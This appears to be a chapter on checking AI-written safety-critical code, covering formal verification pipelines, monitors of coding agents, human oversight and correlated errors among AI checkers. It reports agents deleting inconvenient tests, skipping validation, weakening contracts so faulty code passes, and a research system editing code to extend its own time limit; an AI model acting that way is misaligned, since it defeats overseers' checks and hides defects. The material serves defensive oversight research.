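Most industrial programmers do not write SPARK, and few can read a proof. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE so that the developer and the agent could work in Java, a mainstream language, while other software derived the formal models. FORGE has seven phases:

1. Engineers write numbered requirements in a fixed format.
2. A coding agent writes the Java in stages, starting with the architecture and finishing with a review that lists its own guesses. Tools then compile the code, check that each requirement has code and each piece of code has a requirement, and enforce FORGE's Java rules.
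3. A parser turns the Java into a data structure that other programs can query.
4. A script recovers a state machine from it, which consists of the robot's operating modes and the transitions between them.
5. Templates produce three formal models, one for each verifier.
6. The verifiers check the models, and an audit flags proofs that passed only because there was nothing to prove.
7. FORGE translates each failure into an instruction that names the relevant lines of Java, and the agent revises the code.

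The verifiers check for different defects. Dafny checks each transition against its preconditions and postconditions. FDR4, a model checker, searches the whole state machine for deadlocks, in which no event can trigger a transition, and for endless internal cycles. Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks that every mode has an operation available and that stated facts about the data always hold. If FDR4 finds a mode with no way out, for example, the agent receives an instruction to add a transition there.

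Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on three published robot designs, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the code. To find out whether the feedback loop was necessary, they also collected single drafts written without feedback. In a third experiment, the agent received compiler and translation errors but no verifier results, and stopped once the code compiled and translated without errors.

| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
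|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ground robot that turns away from obstacles | Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | Robot that searches for a gas leak |
| Operating modes | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Single drafts that compiled | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Single drafts that passed everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Full-loop runs that passed everything | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
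| Rounds needed in the full loop | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Runs without verifier feedback that passed everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All 15 full-loop runs succeeded, compared with none of the 30 single drafts. The third experiment is the most informative because its 15 programs compiled and translated into formal models without errors, yet each failed at least one verifier. Only Dafny rejected six of them, and only Isabelle rejected two, so a team that dropped either verifier would have accepted some of these programs. FDR4 was never the only verifier to reject a program. Checking took less than 15 minutes of computing time per run.

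A failed check in these experiments does not necessarily indicate a dangerous fault. All ten SRanger drafts failed Dafny and Isabelle because a name clashed with a reserved word, which does not affect how the robot moves. In the Chemical Detector, the Isabelle proof failed because a final mode did nothing. Wei and colleagues call that behaviour benign in the Java, but the agent had to add an idle step to complete the proof. The result of zero out of 30 therefore shows how rarely a first draft satisfies the whole tool chain, but it does not estimate how often the agent writes unsafe code.

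### What FORGE leaves unproved

FORGE accepts only a restricted form of Java. Each controller must have a single `step()` method that first selects the operating mode and then tests the possible transitions in order of priority. FORGE bans several common features, such as lambdas and conditional expressions, because the extraction script cannot translate them. Wei and colleagues compare these rules with MISRA's, which also make programming less convenient so that tools can check the code. The agent followed the rules without much difficulty. The requirements took more human work because Wei and colleagues had to write them by hand from textbook descriptions and older models.

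The proofs also apply to the extracted models, and nobody has proved that the extraction preserves the meaning of the Java. The script that recovers the state machine is about 4,400 lines long, and an error in it could hide a bug in the robot. The argument a certification authority would want therefore lacks its third phase, from model back to code. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe FORGE's output as evidence for an engineer to review. They add that certification would still require tool qualification, independent checking and validation of the requirements.

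FORGE would probably miss fault A because it takes the conditions for each transition from the Java itself. If the agent wrote `rpm >= 6000`, the extracted models would contain the same comparison, and the verifiers would probably find nothing inconsistent. The link from requirement to code shows that some code exists for the requirement, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether the code is correct. The SPARK contract catches fault A because its limits come from the requirement. A team using FORGE would need to add such a condition separately.

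The trials covered one family of language models and one kind of software, controllers that react to events by switching modes. FORGE cannot yet handle software whose behaviour depends on continuous physical equations or probabilities, which rules out many control problems.

### Machine proof at the end of 2026

Several published scores for language models on proof tasks are now out of date. The FORGE paper cites benchmarks that suggest language models are very poor at proof. On one, models solved about one of 161 problems that required verified code in the proof language Lean. On another, success fell by 92% when a proof had to span several functions. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) describes a tool that uses GPT-4o to add missing annotations to SPARK programs. The tool completed the proofs for about half of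 its benchmark.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude converted the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Work on real software followed within weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

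The method started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned each test into a specification covering every input up to 64 megabytes, then proved that the program meets it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 for each machine instruction. Nobody needs to read them, because a much smaller program checks each step.

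Most of these proofs show that a program doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail an internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specified entry points and assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The engine-speed function would pass such a proof with any of the three example faults, because it always returns an answer, even a wrong one. Claude went further with the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, proving it correct against the published standard, but brake controllers seldom have a public standard that precise.

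Proving software correct differs from proving mathematics mainly in the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agreed centuries ago on what it means. A controller's specification has to cover its operating modes, its sensors and what the driver might do, and any part of it may be wrong. AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) describes how agents and people divided the work in one project. Google DeepMind's agents took four weeks to prove key security properties of the messaging app Signal. They wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, while people wrote 26,000 lines.

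With GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, the team spends longer agreeing on what the software should do. A proof tool then checks the agent's code, and tests cover the parts where proof is impossible. GitHub Next has not published measurements of how much time this saves or how many faults it prevents.

### Embedded C, timing and hardware

Proofs about compiled code suit embedded software, much of which is written in C, because they don't depend on the source language. They also remove the need to trust the compiler. Philipp's SPARK proofs are about the source code, so a compiler bug could still invalidate them in the finished program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family used in most PCs. The security firm Zellic, which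 helped produce the proof, believes it is the first of its kind to be published.

The libraries in Anthropic's project receive an input, process it and stop. A brake controller runs continuously, can be interrupted between almost any two instructions, and reads device registers whose contents may change from one read to the next. A proof about the controller needs a model of the particular chip and its devices. Someone has to write that model and check it against the hardware, although agents may make the writing much less work.

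Timing needs separate evidence, because a proof that a function returns the right answer doesn't show that it returns in time to apply the brakes. ESBMC can express a deadline as a condition on whole numbers, and FORGE's state machines count time in steps. Both depend on knowing how long the code takes on the real processor, which varies with caches and interrupts, so engineers have to measure it or calculate a worst case. To keep encryption code from revealing secret keys through its running time, Philipp made two timing-analysis tools a pass/fail check in the agent's loop. An embedded team could do the same with a deadline test on the target board, though passing it even thousands of times would not prove that the code will always meet its deadline.

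Proofs also normally assume that memory keeps the values written to it and that sensors behave as documented. In Philipp's project, the code that interacts with the outside world is not proved. GNATprove checks only that the rest of the program uses this code according to its contract. A driver for the engine-speed sensor would probably be left unproved too. If its contract specified rpm but the sensor sent quarter-rpm, every proof in the program could pass with fault B still there.

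## Stopping or correcting an agent while it works

A monitor tracks an agent's actions, including the files it opens and changes, the commands it runs and the results it gets. It can catch an agent saving untested code or deleting an inconvenient test. Compilers, tests and provers may miss these actions because they check only the code the agent has written. Runtime monitors work in a similar way but watch the finished product, such as a car or robot.

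### How a monitor follows a run

An agent's run is a sequence of steps, each with some reasoning, an action and a result. The monitor compares the steps so far with a list of process rules, such as "test after every change".

*ActPlane* (2026), which enforces such rules through the operating system, applies this one to the commit, the command that saves a change to the project's history. The agent may commit only if the tests have passed since its most recent edit. Suppose the agent writes the engine-speed function, passes the tests, then tidies the code and accidentally changes `>` to `>=`. A rule that required only an earlier test run would allow the commit. ActPlane's rule requires a new test run, which reveals fault A if one of the tests uses 6000. If none does, the agent can commit the fault without breaking the rule.

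A monitor can react to a broken rule in several ways.

| Reaction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The step stands and the agent receives a message | The agent changed a data format but did not regenerate the code that depends on it |
| Block | The step never runs, and the agent learns why | The agent tries to edit a protected test |
| Roll back | The monitor removes the latest step, and the agent tries again | The agent keeps repeating a failed edit |
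| Stop | The monitor ends the process | The agent tries to commit untested code |
| Call a person | The run pauses until someone answers | The requirement does not give the sensor's unit |

*TellOnce* (2026) points out that a check run before an action can reject it, while one run afterwards can only give feedback. This matters more for cyber-physical systems than for ordinary software, because a team can restore an edited file but not a test rig that a command has damaged.

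Blocking an agent's action works better if the agent learns what to do next. *ContextCov* (2026) turns a project's written instructions into checks that reject a forbidden command, quote the rule and name the permitted alternative. In *ZORO* (2026), the tool will not mark a step complete until the agent has supplied evidence for every strict rule, and the developer can see the evidence as it arrives.

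*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor to choose between allowing an action, redirecting the agent and pausing to ask a person. A pause could help with fault C, the forgotten stop-start system, but only if the monitor detects that the requirement is incomplete.

Monitors that use fixed rules are fast and precise, but *Cadence* (2026) notes that engineers may have to adapt them to each new agent. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that reviews the run so far at fixed intervals and sends guidance when the agent goes wrong. The agent keeps working during each review, so a serious mistake may become irreversible before the review ends.

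An agent can also follow every process rule and still act too early. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a layer that checks whether the agent has made the observations that justify an edit. A team could similarly guard against fault B, the wrong units, by rejecting any code that reads a sensor until the agent has opened the sensor's manual.

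### Limits set before the run

Some actions need no monitoring because the team can prevent them in advance by making folders read-only, cutting off network access or capping spending. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) combines such a limit with a check during the run. It uses hooks, which are small programs that run automatically before or after each action. One hook blocks all edits to the specification folder, and another runs the tests after every edit.

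A similar block would help in a SPARK project, where contracts are usually in separate files from the code that implements them. An agent without write access to those files could not add the precondition `Rpm /= 6000` to make a faulty function pass the prover.

An agent must not be able to change the limits set on it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how the company Sakana AI tested a system that automates research. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

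Hooks can also fail silently, because a run with no active hook looks the same as one in which the agent broke no rule. The hook in *Rebuild Dossier* therefore writes the time and its run count to a small file. An assessor would need such a record before accepting the absence of violations as evidence.

### Loops, stagnation and skipped tests

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, built a monitor that checks the pattern of an agent's steps for problems. It classifies each action by phase, as finding the faulty code, changing it or validating the change. It then represents the run as a graph in which returning to an earlier action forms a loop.

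The study began with an analysis of 4,000 finished runs, in which two agents with four language models tried to repair 500 reported problems in Python projects. In one run, the agent repeated failed edits to the same file 183 times until it reached its spending limit. The live version of the monitor reacts to three patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Reaction | Message to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
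| Plan violation | Submitting a change without validating it | Drops the latest step | Names the skipped phase and asks the agent to follow the intended workflow |
| Oscillation | Repeating a cycle of actions without progress | Drops the latest step | Asks for a summary of the failure and "one decisive next step" |
| Stagnation | Five or more steps of searching without an edit | Keeps the step | "You may be stuck", followed by advice for that phase |

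The monitor keeps the step in cases of stagnation because no single action is clearly to blame and the history may still be useful.

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on 86 problems on which the agent had gone wrong in at least two of three repeated runs.

| Model | Problems | Solved without monitor | Solved with monitor | Gain in percentage points | Average steps, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
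| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 23.5 | 38.1 and 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 13.0 | 41.4 and 28.3 |
| Devstral Small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 6.9 | 99.5 and 39.6 |

These gains amount to about ten more solved problems out of 86. The comparison also favours the monitor, because a problem attempted without the monitor counted as solved only if every repeated run solved it. The shorter runs are more convincing evidence, since oscillation fell by more than 90 percentage points for every model.

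Plan violations were harder to prevent and remained in 9% to 18% of the monitored runs. Liu and colleagues suspect that agents skip validation when they judge the fix good enough. A safety team could reject every submission until the tests pass.

A loop does not always mean that a run is failing. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model in the main analysis, solved more problems than the others but also showed more of the inefficient patterns. Liu and colleagues did not include it in the monitoring experiment, and they did not test how the monitor affects runs that are going well.

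### Checking the reasoning before the agent acts

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it touches a file, and a wrong assumption in that text can affect everything that follows. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, present a way to check the text while the model is still writing it:

1. The system waits for a marker, such as a set number of paragraph breaks or a request to use a tool.
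2. It makes a copy of the run at that point and asks the copy to list its intermediate results in a fixed form, while the original keeps writing.
3. Ordinary code compares these results with the rules.
4. If the results break a rule, the system deletes everything written since the copy, inserts feedback and lets the model continue from there.
5. After five corrections, it gives up and returns no solution.

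When the results are already structured, as in a tool request, the system can read them without prompting a copy of the model. Actions that change something outside the model have to wait for the check so that the system can block them before they take effect.

In the engine-speed example, a rule could compare the unit the model assumes in its text with the unit in the project's sensor list. If the model assumed plain rpm and the list gave quarter-rpm, the check would expose fault B before the agent wrote any code. As with the SPARK contract, somebody must first record the right unit in the list.

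On VERINA, a benchmark for verifiable code, the method reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 64.0% when the researchers applied the same checks only to finished answers. Both allowed four attempts. This comparison isolates the benefit of checking partway through better than the paper's most striking result, a rise from 32% to 88% in a model's score on simulated telephone-support tasks.

Much of that larger gain came from better rules. Rules taken from the written policy alone raised the score to 42%, and rules added after studying some of the agent's runs raised it to 71%. For instance, the policy allowed "at most" 2 GB of extra data, but the task required exactly 2 GB. Gaps in a monitor's rules can let errors through, as can gaps in the specification used for a proof. The rest of the gain came from checking each run against the actions its request called for.

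Checks based on vague rules can also block legitimate actions. This happened with one safety benchmark's rule against using tools before obtaining "the necessary information". Bhat and colleagues prove that intervention does not reduce compliance under certain conditions. One condition is that the checks raise no false alarms, or that intervening after a false alarm is no more likely to derail a sound run than leaving it alone.

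### The same rule for live runs and finished logs

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write process rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. "After an edit, do not commit until the tests pass" becomes:

□(edit → (¬commit U tests_pass))

Here □ means "always", → means "implies", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". After each step, the monitor works out what the rule requires of the rest of the run.

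| Step | Event | What the rule still requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent edits the function | No commit until the tests pass | Undecided |
| 2 | The tests pass | Nothing until the next edit | Undecided |
| 3 | The agent edits the function again | No commit until the tests pass | Undecided |
| 4 | The agent commits | The agent has broken the rule | Violated |

An auditor can run the same program on a finished log, one step at a time, and get the same verdict and the same step. But during a live run, the monitor can check the commit proposed at step 4 and block it, while the auditor learns of the commit afterwards.

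In this method, a language model or ordinary code labels the events, and logic checks their order. Language models were unreliable at checking order themselves. When Alamdari and colleagues asked them whether one event eventually followed another, smaller models began to make mistakes once the events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled that rule but showed a similar decline on a more complex one. A small model that only labelled events, combined with the logic, outperformed much larger models that judged whole logs.

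A coding agent's tools already report most of the relevant events, such as file edits and test results, so labelling them should be easier than labelling events in free text. Labelling is harder for rules such as "understand the hardware before changing the driver", because someone has to decide which observable events count as understanding.

Alamdari and colleagues also tried to prevent violations. Their monitor samples possible continuations of the run and estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it chooses the best of five alternative outputs, reminds the agent of the rule or switches to a model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and task, at least one of these strategies reduced violations without a significant loss of task performance. The tasks were truck deliveries, cooking in a text game and simulated science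 experiments, so the result is weak evidence about coding.

### When intervention makes matters worse

Correcting an agent can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off with three probabilities. A run would fail without help with probability *p*. Intervention rescues a fraction *r* of the failing runs and spoils a fraction *d* of the sound ones. The change in the success rate is therefore:

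change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps when the change is positive:

p × r > (1 − p) × d

p × (r + d) > d

p > d / (r + d)

Suppose *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1. The threshold is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so intervention helps only if more than a quarter of runs would otherwise fail. At *p* = 0.1, 100 of every 1,000 runs would fail without intervention and 900 would succeed. Intervention rescues 30 of the 100 but causes 90 of the 900 to fail, so the success rate falls from 90% to 84%.

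Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict failure. Given one failing run and one successful run, it ranked the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The table compares the success rate without intervention to the best rate from any version of the intervention.

| Task | Model | Without intervention | Best result with it | Change in percentage points |
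|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, factual questions | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA, general assistant tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
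| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

An accurate predictor therefore did not prevent large losses. On HotPotQA, all the runs that interventions spoiled were interrupted in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One agent immediately identified the *Roseanne* star who appears in *Scream 2*, but after three interruptions it used up its remaining steps without answering.

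The published values of *r* and *d* are less reliable than these success rates. For GLM-4.7, Vasudev and colleagues count 58 rescued tasks and 13 spoiled ones across HotPotQA and GAIA. These counts imply a clear gain, but no version of the intervention raised the model's success rate on either benchmark. A team should measure *r* and *d* on its own tasks. The paper recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention, although a pilot that small gives only rough estimates.

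The condition helps explain why Liu and colleagues' monitor did well. Without it, the agent failed on about 90% of their selected problems, so the monitor could correct many failures while risking few successes. The gains may not carry over to an agent that usually succeeds.

Vasudev and colleagues found that letting the agent finish twice and choosing the better result could help more than intervening during a run. With perfect selection, this would raise success on HotPotQA by 7 to 11 percentage points, compared with 4 to 8 for intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. Their only coding test used single attempts at 30 repair problems, without an agent loop, and showed no clear effect.

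### Counting the cost of an undetected defect

This success rate gives a spoiled run and a failed run equal weight, which is wrong for safety. During development, an engineer loses some time when the monitor stops a task by mistake, but an unnoticed defect may end up in the product and injure someone.

Let *c* be the cost of spoiling a sound run and *L* the cost of an undetected defect. Let *p* now be the probability that a run would produce such a defect, and let *r* include defective runs that the monitor stops as well as those it corrects. Ignoring the smaller cost of redoing a stopped task, intervention is worthwhile when:

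p × r × L > (1 − p) × d × c

p > (d × c) / (r × L + d × c)

With the same *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, the threshold falls quickly as defects become more costly.

| Cost of an undetected defect compared with a spoiled run | Intervention is worthwhile if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 25% |
| 10 times | 3.2% |
| 100 times | 0.33% |
| 1,000 times | 0.033% |

At *p* = 0.1, intervention reduces ordinary task success by 6 percentage points but is clearly worthwhile if a defect is 100 times as bad as a spoiled run.

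This holds only if spoiled runs fail visibly. If one in ten of them ends in an undetected defect, the average cost of a spoiled run rises from *c* to 10.9*c*, and the threshold at a cost ratio of 100 rises from 0.33% to 3.5%. If all of them do, the threshold returns to 25%. This favours stopping an agent over redirecting it, because stopping wastes work but adds no new code, whereas a redirected agent may introduce a different fault.

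False stops also do harm that the formula leaves out. If 1% of 1,000 tasks are defective, the same monitor catches three defects and interrupts 99 sound runs. Engineers who see 33 false alarms for each real one may start dismissing every alarm, as with the approval fatigue described earlier, which would lower *r*.

### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Whether a person can intervene usefully depends on what they know and can see. Passi and Singh studied this through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on data from fruit fly videos. Their primer, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, distinguishes steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards.

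Steering the agent meant deciding how much to tell it. The agent did slightly worse with a short prompt that let it choose its own method. A detailed prompt gave it intermediate steps and helper functions, but the run cost more, and one scientist worried that the prompt might "smuggle a solution" into the test. A team writing brake software has less reason to worry about that, because it wants correct code rather than a fair test of the agent. The team still has to know which details matter, and a detailed prompt will repeat fault C if its author has forgotten the stop-start system.

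One researcher monitored the analysis with a simple plot of the movements of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so the two lines should move in opposite directions. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

The plot could not reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent moving data between them could shift every label by one video frame. The code still ran and the graph looked plausible. Fault B is a similar mismatch, but a plot of engine speed against the function's output would show it more clearly, because the function would report errors during normal driving at 2000 rpm.

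The team ran the agents under set conditions and examined the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously. The study therefore offers more evidence about useful warning signs than about live supervision. In one audit, the team found that an agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group instead of averaging across all the flies. By chance, the answer was close enough to pass the test.

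Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button is of little use to people who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They recommend showing people a few meaningful cues rather than everything the agent does, and giving them the time, training and authority to act on those cues.

### Evidence for safety-critical projects

None of these studies tested intervening while an agent worked on software that could injure someone. The coding experiments used Python repairs and benchmark programs, and the others used questions, games, simulations and laboratory data. The studies show that monitors can enforce the order of an agent's steps and break some loops, but they don't show that monitors reduce dangerous defects in embedded code.

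The safety standards discussed earlier do not mention monitors for coding agents. A monitor's log could help show that the team followed its own process, which quality assurance has to check under DO-178C. The log would not replace a review or a test, because an agent can follow the process and still write any of the three example faults. A team that wanted to drop another check because of the monitor would probably have to qualify the monitor as a tool.

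A more relevant trial would give agents embedded-software tasks with known traps, such as a sensor that reports in unusual units, and run each task several times with and without the monitor. Independent engineers would then count the defects left in the accepted code, including any introduced by the monitor's interventions.

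## Independence between the writer and the checkers

A team may have one agent write a function, a second write its tests, a third review the change and a fourth write the monitor for the finished product. If all four agents use the same model and work from the same requirement, they can all misread it in the same way. The tests, review and monitor can then all miss the resulting error, which is a common-cause failure.

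Fault B, the mismatch in units, could do this. Suppose the requirement gives the limits in rpm, and nobody has written down that the sensor reports in quarter-rpm. The first agent writes a function that compares the raw reading with 800 and 6000. The second tests the function with 800 and 6000 and expects no error. The third finds that the code, tests and requirement all agree. The fourth agent's monitor uses the same comparison as the function. When the engine cruises at 2000 rpm, the function wrongly reports an error and the monitor confirms it.

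### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In practice the misses are often correlated. A correlation *c* of 0 means that one checker's misses are no guide to the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both checkers miss exactly the same defects. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ both miss:

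joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + c × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss rates are 0.1, each square root is √0.09 = 0.3, which gives:

joint miss rate = 0.01 + 0.09c

| Correlation between misses | Defects that both miss | Per 1,000 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

At *c* = 0.5, the second checker reduces the undetected defects from 100 to 55 per 1,000, half the reduction an independent checker would achieve. Correlation matters even more for good checkers. If each checker misses 1% of defects, both miss the same defect about 0.5% of the time at *c* = 0.5, roughly 50 times the 0.01% expected if they were independent.

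A few shared misunderstandings are enough to produce a correlation this high. Suppose 5% of defects resemble fault B, and both checkers always miss them. Each checker also misses about 5.3% of the remaining defects, independently of the other, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The joint rate is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. A third checker with the same misunderstanding would lower the joint miss rate only to 5.0%, whereas three independent checkers would have a joint miss rate of 0.1%. Fault B still gets through no matter how many checkers with this misunderstanding the team adds.

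### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a large experiment and found that it did not hold (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986).

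Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

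About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers remembered only one of the two angles at which this happens. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification. They suggested that compilers and tests may catch most individual slips, leaving behind the misconceptions that programmers share. They also cautioned that they had studied only one problem and that N-version programming could still be useful.

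In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent products and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the first 200 tests.

| | Students (1986 paper) | Coding agents (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main trial | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
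| Inputs on which at least two should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which at least two did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The smaller gap between the last two figures for the agents is only weak evidence that they fail more independently, because one poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the overlaps expected by chance. The shared failures came mainly from one mistake, which appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. These programs calculated the circle through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

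Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, because a majority vote removes a mistake made by one program but not one that two programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on boundary values, where fault A (the mistaken `>=`) occurs.

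### Does a different model family help?

Using models from different companies to write and check the code reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

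*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent opinions a panel of nine models provides. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although the items were language questions rather than code.

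Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two checkers that each miss 10%, this would lower the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. However, the measured share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The second model's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

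An experiment on code review supports this. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and review their own and each other's work. The reviewer could rewrite the code but not run it. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
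|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Most of the improvement in GPT-5.5's programs also occurred when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself, so that much did not require a reviewer from a different model family. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three faulty ones but broke 13 working ones. A team could avoid that damage by letting the reviewer report problems but not change the code. Both models now have newer replacements, so a team should test the pairing it intends to use.

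### Keeping tests and reviews apart from the code

The evidence is stronger for deriving tests separately. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by language models and asked five models to write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from only the task description. Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out faults that were easy to find.

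Adding the task description to the code hardly helped, which suggests the models relied mainly on the code once they could see it. Asking them to reason first or to check their own tests did not close the gap. Both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the lines on average, so coverage did not reveal the problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) similarly warns that coverage measured on faulty code may be a poor predictor of whether the tests will find the fault.

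*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same effect with real faults in 318 Java methods. When the models were given the corrected code, 8.5% of their tests exposed the original fault, compared with 3.0% when they were given the faulty code. The models that wrote the most fault-finding tests from correct code were also the most easily misled by faulty code.

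Zhao and colleagues had the model describe what each method should do, then write tests from the description without seeing the code. The tests exposed faults in 73 methods on average, up from 45. When the prompt included both the code and the description, the average was 52. A description based on faulty code can repeat the fault, so a safety team should base the tests on its written requirements instead. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that people still need to check the expected results in the tests.

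Separate tests would not catch fault B if their author had only the same incomplete requirement. The author also needs the sensor's manual.

A fresh session helps less with reviews. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session performed better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session. The fresh-session review and the single review each found only about 27% to 28% of the errors. Song first reported a clearer advantage, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run whose records could not be verified.

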